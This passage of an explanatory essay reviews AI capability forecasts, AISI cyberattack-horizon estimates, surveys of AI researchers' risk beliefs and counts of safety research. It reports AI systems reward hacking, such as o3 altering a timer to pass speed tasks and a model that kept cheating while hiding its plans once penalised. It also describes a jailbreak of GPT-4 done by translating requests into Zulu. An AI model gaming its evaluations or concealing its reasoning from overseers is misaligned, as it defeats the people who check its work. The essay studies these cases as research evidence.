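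Forecasters sometimes expect too much. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, commissioned a series of forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that the forecasters had underestimated progress on tests of AI but overestimated other signs of growth, such as computing power and the number of papers. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists.

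### Cyberattacks

Forecasts of exam scores are only indirectly about danger, but the ability to break into computers is itself a dangerous capability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks it much as METR tracks software work. AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each of its hacking tasks, then finds the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

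In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would make the tasks 2.8 times as long after a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which would make them 5.9 times as long. A network owner who had planned a year's defences on the November estimate would have prepared for less than half the growth that AISI expected three months later. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend implied.

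AISI checked whether one unusual model had distorted the February estimate by recalculating it without each model in turn. The results ranged only from 4.1 to 5.0 months. The tasks were a larger source of uncertainty, because only six would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text each model could process. Without that limit, AISI could not have calculated a horizon. AISI's staff could tell that the new models were better than expected, but not whether progress had permanently sped up.

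The institute also tests models on longer attacks against simulated company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these, called "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. An earlier version, which AISI had already reported on, could not complete it. Shah thinks Google DeepMind can rely on low warning thresholds instead of testing every release. A company that does this would have to set the thresholds low enough to allow for a doubling time that nearly halves in three months.

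### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

Some researchers have argued that certain abilities are unpredictable in principle. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of its examples, models in the GPT-3 family got almost no multi-digit sums right until they reached a certain size, and then got many right.

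Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often came from how answers were scored. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model has the same, independent chance of getting each digit right. If only perfect answers count, raising that chance from 50% to 90% raises the model's score from about 0.1% to about 35%.

| Each digit correct | Whole answer correct |
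|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily in the left column, but in the right column it seems unable to add until the last few steps. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the improvement looked much less sudden. In a large public collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities came from two strict scoring methods.

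This shows that forecasters should look at partial successes. The jump can still be harmful, because some dangers are all-or-nothing. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps. If a model could not retry a failed step and succeeded at each one 90% of the time, it would complete the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it would complete it about half the time. The network's owner cares mainly about whether the attack succeeds, so the strict score is the right measure of the danger, but it gives little warning. AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which gives earlier warning.

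Later researchers had some success at predicting these jumps in ability. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted how well it would do on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared about a hundred public models and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth curve, which could be estimated from weaker models. Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the jump appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. In some cases, this let them predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability without the extra training.

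Some predictions have also failed. On one test, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones because they judged past bets by their outcomes rather than by whether they were sensible. GPT-4 reversed the trend and answered almost every question correctly. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that predicting a model's score on a multiple-choice test requires predicting both the probability it assigns to the right answer and how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong ones.

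All these methods require someone to have written the test already. Forecasters can warn a company that a model will soon be able to plan a known kind of attack, but they can't extrapolate a trend for an ability that nobody has thought to measure. Wei Dai's illegible problems would be among the last that anyone measured.

### Kinds of failure

Predictions of how AI would go wrong have held up better than predictions of when. The best-known early list is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, Chris Olah and four others, including Steinhardt and Paul Christiano. They imagined an office cleaning robot and described five ways it could cause an accident:

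- It knocks over a vase because going around would take longer (a harmful side effect).
- It covers a mess so that its camera can't see it, because its developers reward it for seeing no mess (reward hacking).
- It behaves badly in ways its owner would object to but rarely has time to check (the problem of overseeing a system when supervision is expensive).
- It tries a wet mop on an electrical socket while learning to clean (unsafe exploration).
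- It uses habits from a factory floor that are dangerous in an office (unfamiliar conditions).

Reward hacking appeared almost immediately. In December 2016 OpenAI described an AI system that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the system drove in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, and it never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

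Much more capable models did the same kind of thing. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks where it could see how METR would score it. For instance, when asked to make a program run faster, it altered the timer. On a larger set of general tasks it cheated less than 1% of the time. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted such behaviour, and it answered no every time. This is close to the knowing misbehaviour that Shah had expected to alarm researchers, though o3 harmed nobody.

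The other items on the list have also proved useful. Companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests mostly in widely spoken languages, and in 2023 researchers at Brown University got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time by translating the requests into languages such as Zulu. Like the robot, GPT-4 had trouble with unfamiliar conditions. Unsafe exploration seemed to be a concern mainly for robots until 2026, when AI agents left their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers.

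Credit is harder to assign. Amodei and his co-authors were worried about safety, but most of them also worked on ordinary machine learning at Google, OpenAI and universities. Ordinary researchers had also already come across reward hacking. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for moving closer but forgot to penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles near the start, collecting the reward on each lap. In their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig warn students about a vacuum cleaner that earns points for picking up dirt, so it dumps the dirt on the floor and picks it up again.

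The bicycle is a good example of the four steps working by default. A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell worked out the cause and proved that a certain kind of extra reward avoids the problem. Each position gets a score *S* that is higher nearer the goal, and each move is rewarded by the change in score, *S*(new) − *S*(old). The bicycle then loses on the way out whatever it gained on the way in, so riding in a full circle earns nothing. Russell later became one of the best-known advocates of AI safety, while Ng, who compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, became one of its best-known sceptics.

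Their repair works when developers already know what they want to reward and are adding hints to speed up learning. It doesn't help when the main reward poorly describes what they want, as it did with the robot and o3. The wider field had found the fault by experience and fixed one version of it. People worried about safety predicted that more capable systems would find more ways to exploit the fault, and that developers might not notice. John Wentworth, for example, warned that training can hide a fault. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI penalised a model whenever it wrote down a plan to cheat. The model kept cheating but mostly stopped writing down its plans.

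Lists of successful predictions make forecasters look more accurate than they are, because nobody counts their false alarms as carefully. Safety specialists have also failed to predict important problems. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a list of possible results with the real ones mixed in, and the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising.

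Reward hacking has also persisted even though researchers predicted it. When METR expanded its task collection in 2026, it changed or removed some tasks because models could cheat at them too easily. It still searches every set of results for reward hacking, both automatically and by hand, and several people review suspicious attempts before it publishes a score.

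## What AI researchers say they believe, and how far surveys can tell us

Rohin Shah said in 2019 that an analysis of how AI researchers think could change his mind about whether they would handle dangers by default. Several groups have surveyed researchers since then. In one survey, half gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In another, only 3% named existential risk, the danger that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future, as their greatest worry. Both figures can be accurate, because people can take a danger seriously and still worry more about something else.

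### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

Researchers favoured more safety work well before chatbots became popular. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang et al., 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, and most thought that institutions in the field should review papers for possible harm before publication.

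Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led a longer series of surveys, asking almost the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The largest, the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, ran in October 2023. Her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at any of five conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 replied (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

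In the best-known survey question, respondents estimate the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, reports that the median answer in 2023 was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was higher because some people gave very high probabilities.

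Grace's team randomly gave other respondents one of two narrower wordings, listed in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. One covered only catastrophes that happen because people can't control AI, and the other covered only the next hundred years. Each covers part of what the general question covers, so neither should get a higher answer, but the median answer to one of them was 10%.

The median makes this inconsistency look more serious than it is. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If 51 out of 100 people say 5% and the other 49 say 10%, the median is 5%. If two of the 51 change their answer to 10%, the median doubles. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question.

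The same caution applies to the newest results. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. It analysed 1,580 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The median answer to the general question doubled to 10%, but the mean rose only to 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

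Researchers' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive changed more. AI Impacts asks when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table shows those dates beside the median risk. The 2016 survey asked only about "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, so its risk figure is not strictly comparable.

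| Survey | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% |

These dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. That is 56 years later than the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply, even though machines that could do that should be able to do every job. Grace treats such forecasts as rough and often inconsistent. They are better evidence of whether researchers take a danger seriously than of how large the danger is.

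### A single greatest worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses survey replies from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers to a large online archive. Researchers at University College London ran the survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024. One question was open-ended to avoid suggesting an answer, and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written replies into 51 categories.

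The largest category was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, or roughly 130 people. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and worry mainly about how people will use it.

However, the 3.4% leaves out related concerns that were counted separately: "alignment and control" (4.0%), "disempowerment" (1.0%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%). One reply in the last category said that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety". The four categories add up to 10%, though the share of people is smaller if some replies fell into more than one. Some of the people who named malicious use may also have been thinking of engineered viruses or attacks on power grids, which are dangers from AI capabilities even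 if the AI does exactly what its user wants.

Only 9% of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 87% thought the benefits were greater or the two were about equal. Researchers can hold either of these last two views and still think the risks are high. Bao, Calice and Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by how they rated both risks and benefits. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, the largest group (40.9%) saw high risks and high benefits, while 20.6% were simply positive and 9.5% were sceptical. Among the general public, only 21.2% saw both as high.

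### Why the answers seem to conflict

A homeowner can, without contradicting herself, put the chance of a serious fire at 1%, agree that every house should have a smoke alarm, and name the mortgage as her greatest worry. Someone who asked homeowners only about their greatest worries would hear a lot about mortgages and might wrongly conclude that homeowners don't care about fire.

AI Impacts found the same pattern within a single survey. In December 2024 it asked how much concern various possibilities deserved over the next thirty years. "Substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted, according to 83% of respondents, for AI that makes false information easier to spread, but only 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. These are largely the same people who gave a median 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. If AI Impacts had asked them for their single greatest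 worry, far more would probably have named misinformation than extinction.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from a panel of 272 experts, who included policy advisers as well as AI researchers. The experts rated 24 risks anonymously, saw one another's reasoning and revised their answers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they put the chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 above 10%, even with cost-effective precautions. Yet only 21.6% of them listed dangerous capabilities among their top three concerns. The study's threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the estimates aren't comparable with those of AI Impacts.

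Asking people whether they agree with a statement measures something different. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people, mostly academics who work on machine learning. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so at least one in five must have agreed with both. Someone could agree with both because they think that the danger is real but that activists exaggerate it.

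O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 77% prioritized AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI. The first option is easy to choose because it doesn't commit anyone to doing anything, and few people would say they wanted an unacceptable balance. Respondents who chose it could still disagree about which systems are safe enough to build.

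| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 524 | Should AI safety have a higher priority? | 68% yes |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 | How likely is extinction or disempowerment? | Median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | What one thing worries you most? | 3.4% existential risk |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | 1,580 | How likely is extinction or disempowerment? | Median 10% |
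| Field | Published 2025 | 111 | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agree |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | 272 | What are your top three concerns? | 21.6% dangerous capabilities |

### A dispute about framing

O'Donovan and colleagues think AI Impacts framed its 2023 survey "in ways that undermine the value of its findings". They object that it asked researchers to predict the future as if they had privileged knowledge of it, and that giving a probability hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view.

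Grace had answered many such criticisms in October 2025, before the London paper appeared, and O'Donovan and colleagues cite her answers. She agreed that researchers' guesses are unreliable as forecasts, but pointed out that the survey had disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She also argued that governments have to act on somebody's guess about the future, whether or not anyone writes it down.

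She is right about that use of the numbers. O'Donovan and colleagues also go too far when they write that the survey leaves no room for other ideas of risk, since it asked about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control as well. According to AI Impacts, half the respondents in 2023 got questions about these harms before any mention of extinction.

Their complaint about probabilities is stronger. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), which Grace discusses, some people saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replied that this effect has appeared only once. She also pointed out that someone who means one in a million, but feels obliged to give a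 whole percentage, would write 0 or 1 rather than 5. That reasonably answers the suggestion that everyone secretly means a tiny number, but many respondents may still have had no settled estimate until someone asked for one.

It is also unclear exactly which disasters the respondents had in mind. AI Impacts put disempowerment in the same question as extinction because both would effectively be the end of humanity. Some respondents commented on catastrophes other than extinction, and Grace thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability. Newspapers that report a "5% risk of extinction" therefore claim more than the answers support.

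Shah's argument that developers will be careful out of self-interest requires them to believe that AI could kill them, and the probability they give is a better guide to that belief than their greatest worry. But a researcher's greatest worry is probably a better guide to what they look out for at work. Someone who thinks mostly about misinformation may test a model carefully for false claims and never check whether it behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being watched.

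### People who did not answer

Most of the researchers invited to take these surveys did not complete them. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey (7.6%, the response rate they report) and 5,318 finished it (5.3%). They analysed 4,260 replies (4.3%), which is presumably the source of the 4% that Grace quotes when she compares their survey with hers. Her own rate for 2023 was 15%, counting anyone who entered an answer, and 14% reached the last question. Her rate fell to 10% in December 2024.

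A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose 3 out of every 100 respondents name existential risk, as O'Donovan and colleagues found after rounding. If people with that worry were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, the 3 represent only half as many researchers as they seem to, compared with the other 97. The true share is then 1.5 / (1.5 + 97), or about 1.5%. If they were half as likely to answer, it is 6 / (6 + 97), or about 5.8%. In general, if *o* is the observed share and the worried are *r* times as likely to answer as others, then

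true share = *o* / (*o* + *r*(1 − *o*)).

Existential risk could be the greatest worry of half of all researchers only if those researchers were about 32 times less likely than the rest to answer the survey. That isn't credible, so the survey reliably shows that few researchers name it first, though the exact percentage may be off.

The same calculation changes AI Impacts' results more. In its latest survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or disempowerment. If these respondents were twice as likely to answer as other researchers, the true share of researchers with this view is about 34%. If they were half as likely, it is about 68%.

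Critics disagree about which way these surveys are skewed. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who are unconcerned about AI didn't open the survey, which would make the field look more worried than it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns instead that surveys of AI researchers may attract too many people who are optimistic about the technology's potential.

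Grace's team tried to limit both effects. They said in the invitation only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, paid respondents $50, and sent many reminders. O'Donovan and colleagues sent two reminders and paid nothing. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one of AI Impacts' questions finished the survey, so few people can have quit because the mention of extinction annoyed them.

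Grace also looked at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median risk estimate was 5%, the same as everyone else's. This is good evidence that safety enthusiasts did not inflate the result. But it also means that much of the headline figure comes from people who had discussed the subject a few times at most, and who may not have been ready to act on their answers.

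Open invitations can distort the result far more. The study that reused Grace's question put it to the audience of a public event at Harvard University about existential risk from AI, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The study used slightly different wording and ran more than two years later, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend. Specialists also differ among themselves. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier survey of 44 people, staff at MIRI gave much higher estimates than the other respondents.

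### What researchers know about the arguments

Field suspected that researchers disagree about the danger partly because many have never met the arguments. He asked his respondents how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different aims will tend to share some sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because a system can't achieve any aim while it is switched off. Safety specialists treat this idea as basic, but 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, which concerns how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they can't easily check themselves, compared with 41% for Markov random fields, a specialised tool in ordinary machine learning.

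(Field's abstract gives another figure, that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Both can't be right, since at least 37% said they knew a little about it or more.)

The respondents who knew least about these ideas were also the least concerned, and Field concluded that safety advocates should begin by explaining the ideas. That may be good advice, but his correlation is weak support for it, because people who worry about AI are more likely to read about it and the concern may have come first. His sample also included at most ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

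A researcher can also understand an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in advanced AI. Only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, so at least 14% of respondents had accepted much of the idea without knowing the term. This is mildly encouraging for optimists, who expect ordinary researchers to work out the problems for themselves. Less encouragingly, just over a third agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, an attitude Yudkowsky had complained about in 2017.

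Interviews can show why researchers hold such views. In March 2022 Vael Gates presented around 100 AI experts with the standard arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe and asked what they thought. According to Field, who used 42 of the interview transcripts to write the statements in his own survey, machine learning researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field to philosophical material. So a warning can fail to reach researchers because of its author and vocabulary. This is a milder version of Wei Dai's problem of legibility, and it is easier to fix because someone can rewrite the warning.

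Interviews are also biased, because a person who has just listened to a careful argument may agree out of politeness, or raise an objection they have just thought of and will forget the next day. Gates's interviews are a good source of the reasons researchers give, but they can't reliably show how many researchers believe them.

### Staff at frontier developers

Researchers at frontier developers are the people best placed to notice a new danger, but they are hard to survey. AI Impacts thinks its latest sample probably includes too few of them, because their companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds names. In the London survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Respondents who worked in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI. Field found a similar difference, but fewer than twenty of his respondents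 worked in industry.

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of staff at frontier developers. Google DeepMind used to survey its own researchers, but outsiders know the results mainly from Shah's recollection. An open letter signed by AI company employees in 2026 gives only the opinions of those who chose to sign.

In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, released filmed interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers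 warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of what she said because an AI company pays her.

Palisade says that the people it interviewed are not a representative group. It found them through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are over-represented. It had also released only 12 of the 22 interviews it filmed. The series is good evidence that some well-informed insiders believe the danger is large, but it doesn't show how common that belief is among their colleagues.

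Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risk. He works on safety, so he may well be right about his own job. But if everyone who is worried reasons the same way, a company can keep nearly all of its worried staff, and their worry alone won't slow it down. Irving told Reuters that the companies overestimate how much they need to coordinate, and could simply stop on their own.

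Field also contributed to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems that are best at coding and research for internal use, out of public view. If they are right, fewer and fewer people will be able to notice a dangerous capability early, and academics, who supply most of the answers to these surveys, won't be among them.

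### From beliefs to the four steps

None of these surveys found that most AI researchers dismiss the possibility of catastrophe, which would have been strong evidence against their foresight. The latest median of 10% is close to Shah's rough estimate from 2019, although his covered fewer kinds of catastrophe.

A researcher can believe that AI is dangerous in general and still miss a fault in a particular system. The engineer at the online shop might agree that websites leak personal data, and still forget to check who owns an order. Surveys measure the general belief because it is easy to put in a question. Testing whether researchers would notice and understand a real fault would require showing them one.

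Support for AI safety research is broad. In December 2024, 72% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more or much more of it, and only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. But researchers who want more safety research may expect somebody else to do it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that two thirds of researchers thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the effects. This is a better sign, because many of the respondents create such systems themselves.

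Researchers are divided on whether AI development should slow down. AI Impacts asked what global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In December 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%. Since 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, at least about one in six respondents must have seen that much risk without choosing a slower pace.

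This counts against Shah's argument from self-interest but does not refute it, since he expected developers to stop only after a strong warning. Some respondents may also have thought that the risk was decades away, or that a slower pace would help the wrong countries. But the London survey found a similar pattern. Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

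Most of these answers are also out of date. AI Impacts' latest fieldwork was 21 months old when the results appeared, and the London survey was older still. The respondents had not seen the AI agents of 2025 or the attacks that agents carried out in 2026. These events may have changed many minds. After OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers expected high-level machine intelligence twelve years sooner, but their median estimate of the risk stayed at 5%.

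After the incidents of summer 2026, the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, says almost 40% thought developers of the most advanced AI should slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half favoured either slowing or stopping. Nearly two thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

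More researchers may want to slow down now than in 2024, but this survey can't establish that. Cybernews asked a different question, and even a perfectly random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. AI Impacts could find out by repeating its old question about the pace of development with the same kind of researchers.

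## What researchers and companies do about dangers they already expect

Most researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey wanted more safety research, but a survey can't show whether they do any. People who study what researchers and companies do count what researchers publish, compare companies' safety reports with their own policies, interview or observe staff, and reconstruct individual cases from dated documents.

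Counts of published work cover the whole field but miss unpublished work. A safety report may describe unpublished work, but the company that wrote it chose what to include. Interviews can reveal why people acted as they did, but staff often can't discuss unreleased models and may remember their own role too favorably. An observer who sits in on meetings avoids some of these problems but needs the company's permission. A reconstructed case shows how one decision was made, but not how typical it was. All these methods work worst inside frontier developers, where a new dangerous capability is most likely to appear first.

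### How much research is about safety

Two recent studies counted safety papers by having a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at leading conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers three big machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Safety's share of their papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which was still to come. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covers ten conferences, including some on language and ethics, and found a rise from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. An earlier count by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory covered all AI research and found that only about 2% was on safety, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

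In 2019, Adam Gleave predicted that hundreds of times more people would work on AI safety as advanced AI came closer. The number of safety papers at the three conferences has since grown more than a hundredfold, from 9 in 2019 to 999 in the first two conferences of 2026. Most of the new authors seem to come from outside the safety movement. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one, although the search probably missed about a tenth of affiliations. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary researchers take up safety problems as AI improves. It can't fully show whether they would do so without encouragement, because the safety movement spent those years trying to interest them.

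The subjects of these papers are less encouraging. The table compares the largest subjects with four that bear directly on catastrophe. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its faults. Control researchers look for ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

| Subject | Silva, 2020–2025 | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, 2019–2026 |
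|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 657 |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 286 |
| Alignment training | 398 | 457 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 55 |
| Control | 2 | 9 |
| Biological risk | 1 | 3 |
| All safety papers | 2,182 | 2,328 |

The last four subjects make up 1.3% of the safety papers in one count and 4.3% in the other. Ordinary commercial motives explain work on alignment training well, since a company needs it to sell a useful chatbot, but they are a much weaker explanation for work on systems that might deceive their developers.

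The exact figures depend on how safety research is defined. The definition behind Silva's total of 2,182 papers counts most research on bias as AI ethics, so a broader one would give a larger total. Silva made the count for a different purpose, to argue that safety research ignores harm to Black people, and found that only 8 of the papers mentioned race. Both counts also relied on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so they may contain the same mistakes. When a second company's model disagreed with Silva's labels, a human reviewer sided with the original label 73% of the time. A lot of safety research also never goes to a conference. METR and AISI, for example, publish many of their tests of dangerous capabilities on their own websites.

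### Work that companies don't publish

The same method gives misleading results for companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) sorted 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling steadily at Anthropic, the opposite of what their reputations suggest. But the analyst acknowledged that Anthropic might just have begun to publicise its products more. A reader added that frontier developers rarely share research that makes their best models more capable.

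Suppose a company runs 100 research projects, of which 10 are about safety. It publishes 8 of those, because they help its reputation and reveal little, but only 12 of the other 90. Safety then makes up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its projects. If the company becomes more secretive the next year and publishes only 6 of the 90, safety's share of publications rises to 57%, though nobody has changed what they work on. Publication counts can also understate safety's share of the work. The analyst knew safety researchers at Google DeepMind who said they had more difficulty getting permission to publish.

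### Asking authors to think about harm

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS required every author to describe the possible effects of their work on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) covers the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The median statement was 138 words long, and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337. About 10% of the papers effectively opted out, often with the words "not applicable", which the organisers allowed for theoretical work. Authors used words for benefits more often than words for harms.

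Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely. Some authors described only benefits, and others wrote that the effects were hard to discuss because they would depend on how people used the work. The researchers also cite a small survey in which most authors had spent less than two hours on their statement and many found it a burden.

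Authors had little reason to do more, since the organisers had told them that reviewers could not reject a paper solely for its statement. The short statements are therefore weak evidence of how much researchers could foresee if they tried, but better evidence of how hard they try when they have little reason to, which is closer to what "by default" means.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021 and added a question about harms to a checklist. *MLE Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do machine learning engineering, gives an unusually frank answer. Asked whether they had discussed both the good and the bad effects of their work, the authors answered "No" and explained that they had not yet concretely discussed risks such as badly specified rewards and unsafe changes to models. They evidently saw these risks but submitted the paper anyway. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*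 (2025) blames the format, arguing that a long checklist teaches researchers to think of ethics as bureaucracy.

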